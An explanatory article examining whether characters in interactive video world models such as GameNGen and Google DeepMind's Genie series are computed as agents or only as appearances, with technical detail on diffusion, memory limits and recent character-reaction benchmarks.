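# Are the people in interactive video world models computed as agents or only as appearances?

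## What is an interactive video world model, and who are the people in it?

An interactive video world model is a neural network that generates a moving scene frame by frame and responds to a user's actions as it runs. The user presses a key or types an instruction, and the next frames show a plausible result. This looks like a video game, but the model relies only on regularities learned from recorded video, not on rules that programmers wrote. Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads the Genie models at Google DeepMind, explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that the model simulates everything in the scene "with no game engine running in the background".

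The scenes often contain people, who walk, step aside and turn to look. In Genie 4, which Google DeepMind opened to testers in October 2026, they also talk. No programmer wrote these people and no actor plays them, which raises the question of what the model computes when it generates one. It may compute only how the person would look next, so that their coat and face follow plausibly from the previous moment, which is the "appearance only" view. Alternatively, part of the computation may take in the character's situation and select what the character does based on the character's own goals or beliefs, in which case the model computes the character as an agent.

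The question matters in practice because developers want to train AI agents in these worlds, and an agent would learn different things from a crowd that makes decisions than from one that only looks right. It also matters morally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for moral harm done to minds that exist inside an AI system's own computations. If a generated person were such a mind, mistreating it or switching it off might be a mind crime.

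### Predicting a world one frame at a time

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given its past and an action. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in the mid-twentieth century that a mental model mirrors the structure of the outside world. According to Google, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the term popular among AI developers. Video world models predict pictures, though some other world models predict only in abstract codes.

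Most current interactive video world models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or video by removing the noise in steps. Working directly on pixels would be slow, so the network usually works on latents, which are compressed numerical codes for frames, and a decoder turns each finished latent into a picture. The network's input includes a stretch of past frames, called the context window, and the user's latest action. Giving the network the action, so that a different key produces a different next frame, is called action conditioning.

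Action conditioning separates these systems from ordinary video generators. A passive generator receives its prompt once and produces the whole clip, and in many such models the later frames can influence the earlier ones. An interactive model cannot work like that, because the later actions do not exist yet. Liu and colleagues define it as a model that draws each new frame from a probability distribution, which in words is

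*p*(next frame | all frames so far, all actions so far, any extra instruction such as text)

and then adds the new frame to the history and repeats. As Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, point out, this is a harder problem than generating video very fast. Each frame depends on earlier generated frames, so small errors pile up.

A person in a finished clip does one thing, and a viewer cannot find out what they would have done otherwise. In an interactive model, an experimenter can start twice from the same frame, walk towards the person once and away from them once, and compare what the person does.

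### From Sora to Genie 4

OpenAI's video generator Sora was the first of these systems to attract large claims about simulated people, although it was not interactive. OpenAI presented it in February 2024 in a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*. The report treats Sora as a step towards models that can imitate real and virtual worlds, together with "the objects, animals and people that live within them". "Them" most naturally means the imitated worlds, so OpenAI was promising simulated people without quite claiming that anybody lives inside Sora.

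Most of the evidence in the report is about bodies and objects, such as a painter's strokes that stay on the canvas or a man who leaves bite marks in a burger. OpenAI concedes that Sora does not always change food correctly when someone eats it, and that it gets shattering glass wrong. But when prompted with captions that mention Minecraft, Sora generated the game's world and also controlled the player in it, using what the report calls "a basic policy", or rule for choosing actions. No user was pressing keys, so the same network produced both the world and the player's moves.

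GameNGen, which Valevski and colleagues described later in 2024, did take key presses. It is a diffusion model trained on recordings of DOOM, a shooting game from 1993, and a person can play the result for several minutes. Ten human raters who saw short clips of the real game and the generated one side by side picked out the real game 58 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A convincing picture is therefore poor evidence about what the model computes. The researchers, who knew the system's weak spots, could often tell the two apart within seconds of play.

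Google DeepMind designed its Genie series to generate worlds in general rather than one game. The first Genie made two-dimensional scenes. Genie 2, announced in December 2024, turns a single image into a three-dimensional world that a person or an AI agent can explore with keyboard and mouse (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024, *Genie 2*). The announcement says Genie 2 can model, and so predict, "the behavior of other agents". It illustrates this with short clips and reports no measurements. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*, Genie 2's resolution was 360p, compared with 720p for Genie 3.

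That successor, Genie 3, was the first in the series to run in real time at full quality. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. Users can also type an event into the running world, such as the arrival of a new character. A public version followed in January 2026 as a web app for paying subscribers in the United States, with each generated world capped at 60 seconds (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

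Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced the current model on 27 October 2026, with sound, more natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, adds that characters can speak with the user and with each other. The page gives "a few minutes" of interaction, while Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life*, reports scenes that stay consistent for up to two minutes. Gangwar calls this double Genie 3's limit, which fits Genie 3's one-minute memory better than its few minutes of play.

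| System | Date | Picture | Frames per second | Length | Input while running | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | February 2024 | up to 1920×1080 | not stated | up to 1 minute | none | OpenAI |
| GameNGen | 2024 | 320×240 | 20 | several minutes | key presses | Valevski and colleagues |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | not stated | up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | keyboard and mouse | Parker-Holder and colleagues; Engadget |
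| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | 24 | a few minutes | navigation, typed events | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | not stated | not stated | a few minutes | camera movement, live prompts | Google DeepMind |

The Genie 3 announcement listed accurate modelling of interactions among several independent agents as an open research problem, and the Genie 4 page still does.

### What a conventional game stores about a monster

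DOOM is a good comparison because it exists in both forms. In the original game, every monster is a separate program object. Doom Wiki describes two records behind each one. One record is for the monster's class, such as the imp, and sets the starting hit points, movement speed, reaction time and sounds. The other is for the individual monster, such as the imp in the exit room of the first level, and stores its position, momentum, current state and current target.

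Written rules then move the monster between states. Game Developer's *The AI of DOOM 1993* explains that a monster walks on the spot until it sees or hears an enemy. It then heads for its target, attacks if the situation allows and goes back to the chase. It enters a "pain" state only when something hurts it. The game stores each imp's target, so a programmer can look up what a particular imp is after, though this doesn't amount to much of a mind.

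GameNGen has no such record. Valevski and colleagues define the original game as a hidden state (the contents of the program's memory), a rule for drawing that state on the screen, a set of key presses, and a rule for how the state changes. Their definition of the simulation keeps the frames and key presses but drops the hidden state. The network is trained to match the next frame, and any information it uses about a particular imp must come from the last 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play.

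Valevski and colleagues suggest that GameNGen can infer whether the enemies in an area are dead from the ammunition and health counters at the bottom of the screen. Repeatedly shooting at nothing may also make an enemy appear, because the automated player that produced the DOOM training recordings usually shot when enemies were present.

This seems to count against the idea that there is an agent behind the picture, at least in GameNGen, but it doesn't settle the matter, even for bodies. Valevski and colleagues offered these explanations as likely ones, based on watching the system play, and a network can carry information without having been given a labelled place to store it. Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional map of its worlds, yet Parker-Holder and Fruchter show trees beside a building that stay the same as they go in and out of view. A network that can do this for a tree could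 perhaps do it for a person's position, and maybe for more than that.

Game programs and world models also differ in how they handle a character who leaves the picture. An imp that has noticed the player keeps hunting behind a closed door because the game program keeps updating the imp's record. Liu and colleagues observe that in several recent world models, including ones built to handle moving objects, only the part of the world in view changes. In such a model, a passenger who walks off screen has no location and does nothing until the camera turns back. They name one system, LiveWorld, that tries to keep unseen regions changing.

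### The player, the person addressed and the crowd

These scenes contain different kinds of "people". The player character is the figure or viewpoint that the user controls. There is certainly an agent involved here, but it is outside the model. Google DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an AI agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, the world model received SIMA's movements but had no access to its goal. The model still has to fill in everything a key press doesn't specify, such as gait and balance, and it occasionally adds too much. One Genie 2 outtake shows a character doing parkour when it should have been snowboarding, with a joking caption that the character "prefers" parkour.

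A non-player character, or NPC, has no outside controller. The most interesting NPCs are those that someone talks to. In Google's interview, Jack Parker-Holder, Fruchter's co-lead, imagines a school class walking through ancient Rome and asking a passer-by what is happening. A sensible answer would have to depend on the question, where the passer-by is standing and what has just happened in the street. If a video world model computes agents anywhere, it seems most likely to do so in exchanges like this. Outside help is also easiest to miss here, since in Genie 4 a separate Gemini model plans complex events and some of an NPC's apparent decisions may be Gemini's.

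One sample prompt on Google DeepMind's page describes a rural Japanese railway station in the 1980s, with a single inspector close to the camera and a platform full of passengers who stand, walk and board. The user will never speak to most of them. General knowledge of how crowds move may be enough to generate such a passenger, much as general knowledge of wind is enough to generate a moving tree. So a model may compute one person in a frame as an agent and another only as an appearance, and how it computes a person may change when the user walks up and asks them a question.

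### The steps between appearance and agent

"Computed as an agent" combines several claims that can be true or false separately. The inspector on that platform can serve as an example.

The least demanding claim is that the model tracks a body. The inspector walks behind a pillar and comes out on the other side at the right moment, with the same face and uniform. To generate this, the model has to keep track of his position and identity while he is hidden. It would have to do the same for a luggage trolley, so tracking alone is not evidence that the model computes him as an agent.

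A more demanding standard requires a rule that maps the character's situation to an action. For example, when a suitcase falls onto the track, an inspector raises an arm if he is facing it and otherwise carries on as before. His action depends on what is in front of him, which may differ from what is in front of the camera. The monsters in DOOM meet this standard with a few lines of code, so a character can meet it with very little internal computation.

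A character needs more than this to have beliefs and goals of his own. Suppose somebody moves the suitcase while the inspector's back is turned. If the model computes a belief that is his, he goes to where he last saw the suitcase, but if the scene as a whole drives him, he may walk straight to the new spot. Similarly, if he has the goal of reaching the train and one route is blocked, he takes another. However, films and home videos are full of people who search in the wrong place, so a model could reproduce the look of a false belief without representing one. A planner outside the scene might also hold the goal that the inspector should stop the train, but that would be a director's goal for the character rather than the character's own.

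The last claim is that the inspector has experience, meaning that it feels like something to be him. This does not follow automatically from the other claims. Philosophers disagree about whether the right computation is enough for experience, and there is no agreed test for determining from the inspector's behaviour whether he has it.

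## How does the model compute a person from one frame to the next?

GameNGen, the neural version of DOOM, is the best system to follow step by step because its developers published the design in detail. Suppose a player stands in a corridor with a guard at the far end and presses the forward key. The next frame has to show the corridor slightly closer and the guard slightly further into his stride.

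### One step of generation

The network works from compressed versions of recent frames. An encoder turns each patch of 8 by 8 pixels into four numbers, so a frame becomes a grid of latents 40 cells wide and 32 high. A guard 24 pixels wide and 48 tall covers about 18 of the grid's 1,280 cells, and nothing in the grid marks those cells as a person.

Valevski and colleagues built GameNGen from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a network that generates still images from written descriptions. They replaced the description with the player's last 64 key presses, each represented by a short code that the network learns during training. The network reads these codes through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on all the key presses and weight them by relevance. It also receives the latents of the last 64 frames, stacked with the latent of the new frame so that each cell lines up with the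 same cell in the earlier frames.

The new frame starts as random noise. The network estimates how to turn the noise into a clean latent, moves part of the way there, and runs again on the result. GameNGen does this four times per frame at about 10 milliseconds a run, and the decoder takes another 10 to turn the finished latent into pixels, for a total of 50 milliseconds per frame, or 20 frames per second. More runs per frame did not improve the picture. Valevski and colleagues suspect this is because DOOM has a limited range of images and 64 past frames leave little uncertainty about the next one. The finished latent then joins the stack, the oldest one drops out, and the process starts again with the next key press.

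Write *o*ₙ for frame number *n* and *a*ₙ for the key that the player presses while it is on screen. GameNGen then draws each new frame from

*p*(*o*ₙ | *o*ₙ₋₆₄, …, *o*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₆₄, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

The model generates the walls, the player's gun and the guard together from the same random noise. If the past doesn't determine whether the guard turns left or right at the end of the corridor, the starting noise can. Running the same moment twice with different noise might produce a guard who turns left in one run and right in the other, and in that case nothing in the network had determined the direction beforehand. This doesn't rule out an agent, since a game programmer can also make a monster choose at random.

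### What the training rewards

During training, the network receives a stretch of recorded play and the frame that followed it, with noise mixed into that last frame. Let *x*₀ be the clean latent of the frame, *ε* the noise, and ᾱₜ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the frame survives at noise level *t*. The mixture is

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · *ε*

The network has to predict a particular combination of noise and frame, called the velocity:

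*v* = √ᾱₜ · *ε* − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · *x*₀

Anyone who has the mixture and the velocity can recover the clean frame by arithmetic, as √ᾱₜ · *x*ₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · *v*. The training loss is the average squared error of the network's estimate *v̂*:

*L* = average of ‖*v* − *v̂*(*x*ₜ, *t*, past latents, past actions)‖²

No term in this loss refers to guards. The loss sums the error over all the cells, so a guard who covers 18 of 1,280 accounts for about 1.4 percent of the terms. If computing where he is going makes those 18 cells easier to predict, training rewards the network slightly for doing so. The reward is larger when he is close enough to fill the screen.

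The recordings matter as much as the loss. Valevski and colleagues first trained an automatic player by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) and recorded it throughout its training, from random key presses to competent play. GameNGen learned from 70 million examples from these recordings, so it learned how monsters behave around this one player. It makes mistakes in places the automatic player never explored and with actions it never tried. A model would have to extrapolate a guard's reaction to something no recorded player ever did.

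### Drift, and what the quality figures measure

The past frames used in training are all real, but during play the network has to build on its own slightly faulty frames. Even with the player standing still, the picture degraded severely after 20 to 30 frames, or little more than a second. Valevski and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past frames during training, at strengths of up to 0.7, and giving the network the noise strength as an extra input. This trains the network to correct errors in past frames instead of copying them.

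*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* tested GameNGen by giving it a true history from play it had not trained on and comparing its next frame with the real one. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the pixels get closer to the true ones, was 29.4 decibels, about the same as for a heavily compressed JPEG photograph. LPIPS, which compares images by the features that a trained vision network extracts and where lower is better, was 0.249. Over longer runs this kind of comparison is not very informative, because small differences in movement speed add up and the generated game diverges from the real one after a few frames.

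The human raters had a slight edge over guessing on ordinary short clips, but did no better than chance on three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play. A monster whose target changed at random every few seconds could still look convincing in a three-second clip, so this test doesn't show that monsters behave consistently. The pixel scores don't show it either. The survey *World Models* (2026) nonetheless cites GameNGen and counts "consistent enemy AI behavior" among the things that emerge from training on gameplay video alone.

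A further experiment varied how many past frames the network receives. In models with a shorter training run, going from one past frame to four raised the PSNR from 20.9 to 22.3 decibels, and going from four to 64 added only another 0.1. PSNR probably captures very little of what a longer history contributes, since nearly all the pixels in the next frame follow from the last few frames, and the exceptions (a door that the player opened three seconds ago, a monster that has noticed the player) cover little of the screen. Valevski and colleagues conclude that making good use of a longer history would probably take a different architecture or training scheme.

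### Learning the actions from video alone

GameNGen needs a record of which key the player pressed at every moment. Internet videos have no such record, but Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found a way to do without one in *Genie*. They trained the first Genie on 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games.

Their method has the model infer the actions. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes what changed by choosing one of eight codes. A second network then has to reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes hold very little information, so the two networks do best when the code captures the most important part of the change that can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, this is usually what the player character did. After training, a user replaces the encoder by picking a code at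 each step, and a third network, the dynamics model, predicts the next frame from that code and the frames so far. Users have to find out by trial what each code does, but Bruce and colleagues found that the meanings stay the same from one world to another.

Genie has only one code per frame, for the whole picture. An enemy on the next platform gets no code of its own, so its movements have to come mainly from the dynamics model's prediction. Roughly speaking, the user controls the figure on the screen that is hardest to predict from past frames. The dynamics model handled sequences of 16 frames at 10 frames per second, so it had less than two seconds of history for predicting anyone's movements.

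(The first Genie was not a diffusion model. It represented each frame with tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 and filled in the missing ones over 25 rounds.)

Google DeepMind has published less about the later versions of Genie. Genie 2 is a latent diffusion model, and Parker-Holder and colleagues describe its central part as a large transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer has a causal mask, so each frame can draw on earlier frames but never on later ones. Genie 2 uses attention to draw on those earlier frames, whereas GameNGen stacks them. Genie 2 also uses guidance, a technique that exaggerates the effect of an input, to make the picture follow the user's key presses more closely. Guidance does not stop the model from adding characters of its own, and in one outtake a ghost appears in a garden while the user is pressing nothing.

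Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that Genie 3's network must refer several times a second to a history that grows as the user plays, but they do not describe the network. In Genie 4 it is harder still to tell where the memory is stored, because Hadsell and colleagues credit Gemini models with reasoning that helps keep a simulation coherent and continuous. Some of what a Genie 4 world retains about a character may therefore be in a language model and not in the part that generates frames.

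### A guard behind a pillar

Suppose the guard in the corridor has a wound in his left arm from an earlier shot and is on his way to ring an alarm bell. He walks behind a pillar.

If he is out of sight for one second, GameNGen's context window still includes about two seconds in which he was visible. The latents from those two seconds contain his speed, his direction and the wound, so the network can in principle compute when he should reappear and which arm should be bleeding. The frames contain only indirect evidence of his purpose, such as a straight path towards the bell, and that evidence helps only if the network learned in training to associate such paths with bells.

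Suppose instead that the player turns to look at a bare wall for five seconds. GameNGen's window covers a little over three seconds, so all 64 frames now show the wall. When the player turns back, the network has to put something in the corridor, so we need to check where information about the guard could remain.

GameNGen feeds its latents back without first turning them into pixels, so the latents that depict the wall could in theory also carry a faint signal that a wounded guard is heading for the bell. But nothing in the training teaches the network to produce such a signal, because the past frames always come from the recording and the network never receives its own output as input during training.

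The counters at the bottom of the screen carry over from one frame to the next as long as they stay visible. They would show that the player has fired some ammunition, but not that the shot hit this guard in this arm.

The network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, store general patterns, such as what corridors like this one usually contain and where guards usually stand. The model can generate a very plausible guard from these patterns, but they don't include the event in this game that left this guard's arm bleeding.

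A transformer like Genie 2's could also store the activity it computed for earlier frames and reuse it, as language models commonly do with earlier inputs. Information from a frame could then influence later frames even after that frame had dropped out of the window. It is unclear from the announcements for Genie 2 and Genie 3 whether either model works this way.

When the model has kept no record of the guard, it may lose the whole corridor too. In Oasis, a playable model that imitates Minecraft, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground made the model lose the place and generate a new one. If the corridor is still there, the guard may be missing, or a healthy stranger who shows no interest in the bell may be standing in his position.

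Genie 3's longer memory would cover the player's five seconds at the wall, but the last frames that show the guard show him at the pillar. If the model reproduces them accurately, he will still be there when the player turns back, although he should have reached the bell by then. *LiveWorld* (2026), which presents the system of that name, calls this the out-of-sight dynamics problem. Memory that keeps buildings in place is not much help with it, because the guard should have moved. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tested whether the state of a scene keeps changing while the view is interrupted, and found that models with a controllable camera strongly tend to produce static scenes. The models that did change the scene were harder to steer.

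Some developers have added components that keep track of what is out of view. LiveWorld separates the fixed background from the things that move, and keeps updating the moving things while they are out of sight. *World Observer* (2026) instead generates a panoramic video alongside the user's view, as a running record of everything the user cannot see. It also identifies a weakness in existing tests, which ask a vision-language model whether an object's return looks natural. A guard who steps out on the far side of the pillar looks natural whether the model tracked him while he was hidden or generated him anew when he reappeared.

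With either system, the guard could reach the bell while the player faces the wall, and he might still have his wound. But a panoramic video stores only where he is and how he looks, so the network has to infer his purpose again from his movements.

### Adding the state back in

*StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot reliably learn the rules of a game from pictures and key presses alone. It tests this on Street Fighter 3, in which a fighter who runs out of health has lost and a special attack requires a full skill meter. In one clip from the strongest rival model, a fighter with zero health stays on his feet and keeps attacking. In another, the player loses all his health and then celebrates victory. This doesn't look like a failure of memory alone, because Street Fighter normally displays the health bars on the screen. The model generated the next frames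 without applying the rule that a fighter with no health has lost.

StatePlay adds a second, smaller network beside the one that generates the video. The smaller network predicts five numbers for each moment: the timer, the two fighters' health and their two skill meters. The two networks exchange information through attention as they run, and the training data includes the true numbers, copied from the game's memory.

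On 100 test clips, StatePlay scored 0.947 for state alignment, which measures how close its five predicted numbers are to the true ones. Lin and colleagues calculated the score by scaling the error in each number to a common range, averaging the errors, and subtracting the average from 1. The score doesn't take the picture into account, so they had two other AI models judge whether the picture followed the rules. These judges passed 82 and 78 percent of StatePlay's clips, compared with 64 and 60 percent for the best rival, which was trained on the same clips without the five numbers. So the numbers helped, although the model trained on video alone also got the rules right more often than not.

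The StatePlay researchers also built a version in which a single network computes both the numbers and the picture. Its state alignment was 0.943, practically the same as StatePlay's, but the judges passed only 65 and 68 percent of its clips. The network computed a fighter's health correctly and then often generated a picture that didn't match it. A network might likewise represent a guard's purpose without the purpose affecting how he moves, and it would then hardly be his goal in any useful sense.

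StatePlay's clips last five seconds and come from one game. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GameDirector*, an overlapping team, tried for a full minute of play and took the state out of the video model altogether. In GameDirector, a small network checks the generated frames four times a second for hits. Ordinary program code then subtracts the damage from the player's or the boss's health, which it keeps as a plain number:

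new health = max(0, old health − strength of the attack)

Every five seconds, a second small network estimates how far apart the two fighters are and which way they face. A language model uses these estimates to choose the boss's next move from a list, and the code blocks any move that the rules forbid. The video model then receives the move as a sentence like "the boss stands still and swings its hammer" and generates the video.

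The two judging models rated the rules intact in 98.5 and 99.6 percent of cases. None of the four alternatives, which let the video model handle the rules itself or predict the state, scored above about 34 percent. GameDirector's 100 percent state alignment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same hit detector both updates the health and checks the updates, and it is right about 93 percent of the time. A version modelled on StatePlay scored 72 percent on this measure. This can't be read as a simple decline from the earlier 0.947, because state alignment measures agreement with detected hits, while the earlier figure measures distance from the true numbers.

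The 34 percent also may not apply to video models in general. Lin and colleagues generated the minute of play in five-second pieces, each starting from the last frame of the previous one, so the purely visual versions had only that frame as a record of what had happened before. Genie 3, which has a one-minute memory, might do considerably better under the same rules.

In GameDirector, a language model outside the video generator chooses the boss's action once every five seconds, using a distance, an angle and a list of skills. The boss is an agent in a loose sense, because the language model selects its actions in response to its situation, but the network that generates its body has no part in the choice. Other systems give each character its own control signal inside the video model, where choosing an action and generating the body are less clearly separated.

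### No program for the guard

Unlike the original DOOM, a plain video world model has no separate program or record for the guard, and the same weights process his cells and the cells of the wall behind him. GameNGen passes only latents and key presses from one frame to the next, so the network has to recompute anything it works out about the guard for every frame. It runs four times per frame, so it has to do this 80 times a second.

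The guard could still have a purpose even if the network has no place to store it. Suppose his purpose follows from what has happened in the last three seconds. A game program would compute the purpose once and store it. A network could instead learn to recompute the same purpose from those three seconds each time it's needed, and the guard would behave identically. The training loss allows this wherever it makes the guard's pixels easier to predict, but doesn't require it, and a rule of thumb about how guards move may predict them nearly as well with less computation.

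The limit on memory is firmer. If the guard made a decision five seconds ago and nothing on the screen has shown it since, that decision cannot affect what GameNGen generates now. The network must be able to reconstruct any purpose he has from the last 64 frames and key presses. The architecture alone doesn't show whether video models learn to do this, so researchers have to look for evidence in the characters' behaviour and, with probes, in the network's internal activity.

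## What makes a character respond?

Suppose a user walks up to the inspector on the Japanese railway platform, and the inspector turns his head and nods. The nod could have several causes. The video model may have learned from its training videos that people tend to nod at someone who comes close. The user may have typed "the inspector nods", or given the model a standing rule, "if a passenger comes close, nod", which it applied when the user approached. Or a language model may have followed the scene, planned a greeting and sent the video model a line of text describing it.

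All of these could produce the same picture, but they differ in who or what chooses the action. If the nod is a learned pattern, any choice happened inside the video network. If the user typed it, the user chose. If it follows a rule, the rule's author chose the action and the network only had to work out when to perform it. In the last case, the language model chose the action and the video network drew it. A reaction on the screen is therefore poor evidence that the video model computes an agent until we know what text the model received and when.

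### Reactions learned from footage

GameNGen is the clearest case, because its network receives only frames and key presses. When one of its monsters turns and fires, no text prompt is involved. In the original game, the monster's program made that choice, and the network learned what such choices look like. *Incantation* (Zhu, Xing et al., 2026) mentions a more recent example, COMBAT, which generates an opponent for the fighting game Tekken 3. The opponent reacts to the player, but users cannot direct its strategy, so if anything selects its punches, it must be the network.

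A model can learn reactions from footage only if the footage contains them. In many DOOM recordings, monsters react to the player. In a first-person world the user takes the camera's position, but people in ordinary video often ignore the camera.

*HelloWorld* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same video generator, fine-tuned in different ways to produce characters that greet the viewer. One version was trained on real footage without social interaction. Another was trained on clips that the generator itself had made, in which characters look at the camera and act towards it. The version trained on real footage performed the requested action in 36 percent of tests, compared with 41 percent for the other. Its human characters looked on average 51 degrees away from the camera, compared with 40 degrees for the other. In the published examples, its characters make the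 gesture but don't face the viewer.

A character may make eye contact with the user because people in the training clips looked into the camera. The model can produce this eye contact without any representation of a user.

### A greeting at the press of a button

HelloWorld, from the University of Tokyo and Alaya Lab, starts from an image of a character and a text prompt. One part of the prompt describes the scene, and another describes a reaction, such as a man waving to the viewer. The user also supplies a camera path and the time of an interaction button press. The press opens a window of a few seconds in which the man should wave.

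The button works through cross-attention, the mechanism that GameNGen uses for key presses. In a text-driven generator, every patch of the video computes a score for every word of the prompt, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. HelloWorld adds a mask *M* to the scores first:

weights = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d* + *M*)

Here *Q* stands for the video patches, *K* for the words, and √*d* keeps the scores in a convenient range. The mask has one entry for each pair of patch and word. The entry is −∞ if the patch belongs to a frame outside the window and the word belongs to the description of the reaction, and 0 otherwise. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, and *e* to the power of −∞ is zero, so the word has no weight for that patch. If the window runs from second 3 to second 6, a frame at second 2 can use the words for the street and the man's coat,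 but not the words for his wave. The mask needs no training, and Ouyang and colleagues also apply it to the soundtrack, so that a spoken greeting falls inside the window more often too.

The mask blocks only the direct influence of the text. Frames still exchange information, and HelloWorld generates all the frames in a clip together. A frame just before the window could therefore be influenced by the coming wave through neighbouring frames. This may explain some of the mistimed reactions, but it may also make the arm start moving smoothly.

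To test the model, Ouyang and colleagues collected 120 images of people, animals, toys and robots. A language-model agent designed two to four suitable reactions for each image, such as a dog wagging its tail. Combining these with four camera movements and an early, middle or late button press gave 400 test cases with 101 kinds of reaction. Every model received the same text and camera movement and generated ten-second clips. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, then chose the character's action from eight options and the time of the reaction from three segments. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time for the action and 33.3 percent for the timing. A separate program estimated where the human characters were looking.

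| Model | Correct action | Correct timing | Gaze away from camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelloWorld | 41.4% | 81.7% | 40.2° |
| LingBot-World | 50.5% | 39.5% | 59.0° |
| SANA-WM | 38.5% | 30.9% | 56.8° |
| Warp-as-History | 33.8% | 35.2% | 52.8° |
| WorldPlay | 10.5% | 41.2% | 63.5° |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 8.0% | 37.5% | 77.2° |
| LTX-2.3 (HelloWorld's base, no camera control) | 42.5% | 52.6% | 38.1° |

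The mask clearly produces the good timing. When Ouyang and colleagues switched it off, timing accuracy fell to 36.7 percent, close to chance, and the character greeted the viewer at an arbitrary moment even when the prompt stated the time in words. The 81.7 percent figure excludes clips in which the judge noticed no interaction, so it measures timing accuracy only among characters that the judge saw interact.

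What they did was often wrong. The judge recognized the requested action in only 41.4 percent of HelloWorld's clips, fewer than for LingBot-World. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a character who waves from start to finish gets full credit for the action, and a mask that confines the wave to three seconds makes it easier to miss. Still, switching off the mask raised HelloWorld's action score by only about one point. Thirty human raters who compared pairs of clips preferred HelloWorld anyway. In 72 percent of comparisons with LingBot-World they felt that HelloWorld's character was interacting more with them. (The gaze figures are a little harder to read than they look, because a clip in which the program found no face counts as 90 degrees.)

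HelloWorld takes about a minute to generate ten seconds of video. The user must set the camera path and the timing of the button press before generation begins, and can't change anything after that. Nothing in the character's situation leads to the wave. Whoever wrote the text chose the wave, the button press set its timing, and the network filled in details such as which hand to raise.

### A rule for one fighter

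*ReactiveGWM* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the timing of a response to the network. The model generates two-dimensional fighting games in which a user can give a non-player fighter a rule such as "if a player throws a shuriken, then jump to dodge it". The first version appeared in May 2026, and the current one covers two games: Street Fighter III, with two fighters on screen, and the open-source Hikou no Mizu, with two to six. Each game has nine of these rules, including retreating when an opponent comes close and striking back when an opponent's attack misses. One rule in Hikou no Mizu requires the fighter to kick a player whom someone else has just hit. A user can also instruct the fighter to do nothing.

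The fighters can look exactly alike, so the model needs some way to attach the rule to one of them. It starts from an outline of each character in the first frame. Each outline gets a handle, a list of numbers that works like a name tag, and the model adds a weak copy of the handle to the patches that the character covers:

new patch = old patch + 0.25 · *m* · *h*

where *h* is the handle and *m* is the share of the patch that lies inside the outline. The same handle then marks the character's text. In cross-attention every word has a key, which determines which patches it matches, and a value, which is the content those patches receive. ReactiveGWM puts the handle into the key only:

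key = *W*ₖ · word + *W*ₕ · *h*

value = *W*ᵥ · word

The network learns the *W* matrices. A patch of the second fighter tends to match words that carry the second fighter's handle, and it receives their plain meaning. A player's text is a command such as "ACTION=jump", which can change every 0.2 seconds, while a non-player fighter's text is the rule, which stays the same for the whole clip.

The handles are added only to the first frame. After that, the network must infer from earlier frames which fighter is which, so a rule stays with its fighter only as long as the network tracks his body. Wang and colleagues shuffled the handles among characters during training to keep the network from associating a handle with a particular costume or with the role of player.

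The network receives no signal that a character should now respond. Wang and colleagues describe it as inferring from the video so far whether the condition for a response holds. It probably has to do this for rules about distance or missed attacks. It may not have to for the shuriken, because the non-player fighter's patches can in principle attend to every character's text, including the player's command to throw. The fighter's jump may therefore depend as much on the word for a shuriken in that command as on the shuriken shown in the video.

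Two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, scored the generated clips and, for comparison, footage from the real games. Each cell shows Gemini's score first and GPT's second, both averaged over three rounds of judging. The scores varied little between rounds.

| Clips | Action accuracy | Selection accuracy | Joint reactivity | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikou no Mizu, real game | 97.5 / 100 | 97.8 / 100 | 98.9 / 100 | 98.7 / 100 |
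| Hikou no Mizu, ReactiveGWM | 88.9 / 96.3 | 95.0 / 100 | 76.7 / 76.7 | 79.3 / 78.8 |
| Same, without handles | 66.7 / 54.3 | 15.0 / 15.0 | 26.7 / 23.3 | 79.4 / 78.2 |
| Same, without rules | 88.9 / 87.7 | 95.6 / 98.3 | 17.8 / 13.3 | 60.3 / 63.1 |
| Street Fighter III, real game | 100 / 97.0 | 100 / 100 | 96.7 / 100 | 99.7 / 99.8 |
| Street Fighter III, ReactiveGWM | 99.0 / 97.0 | 100 / 100 | 91.1 / 91.1 | 71.9 / 82.5 |

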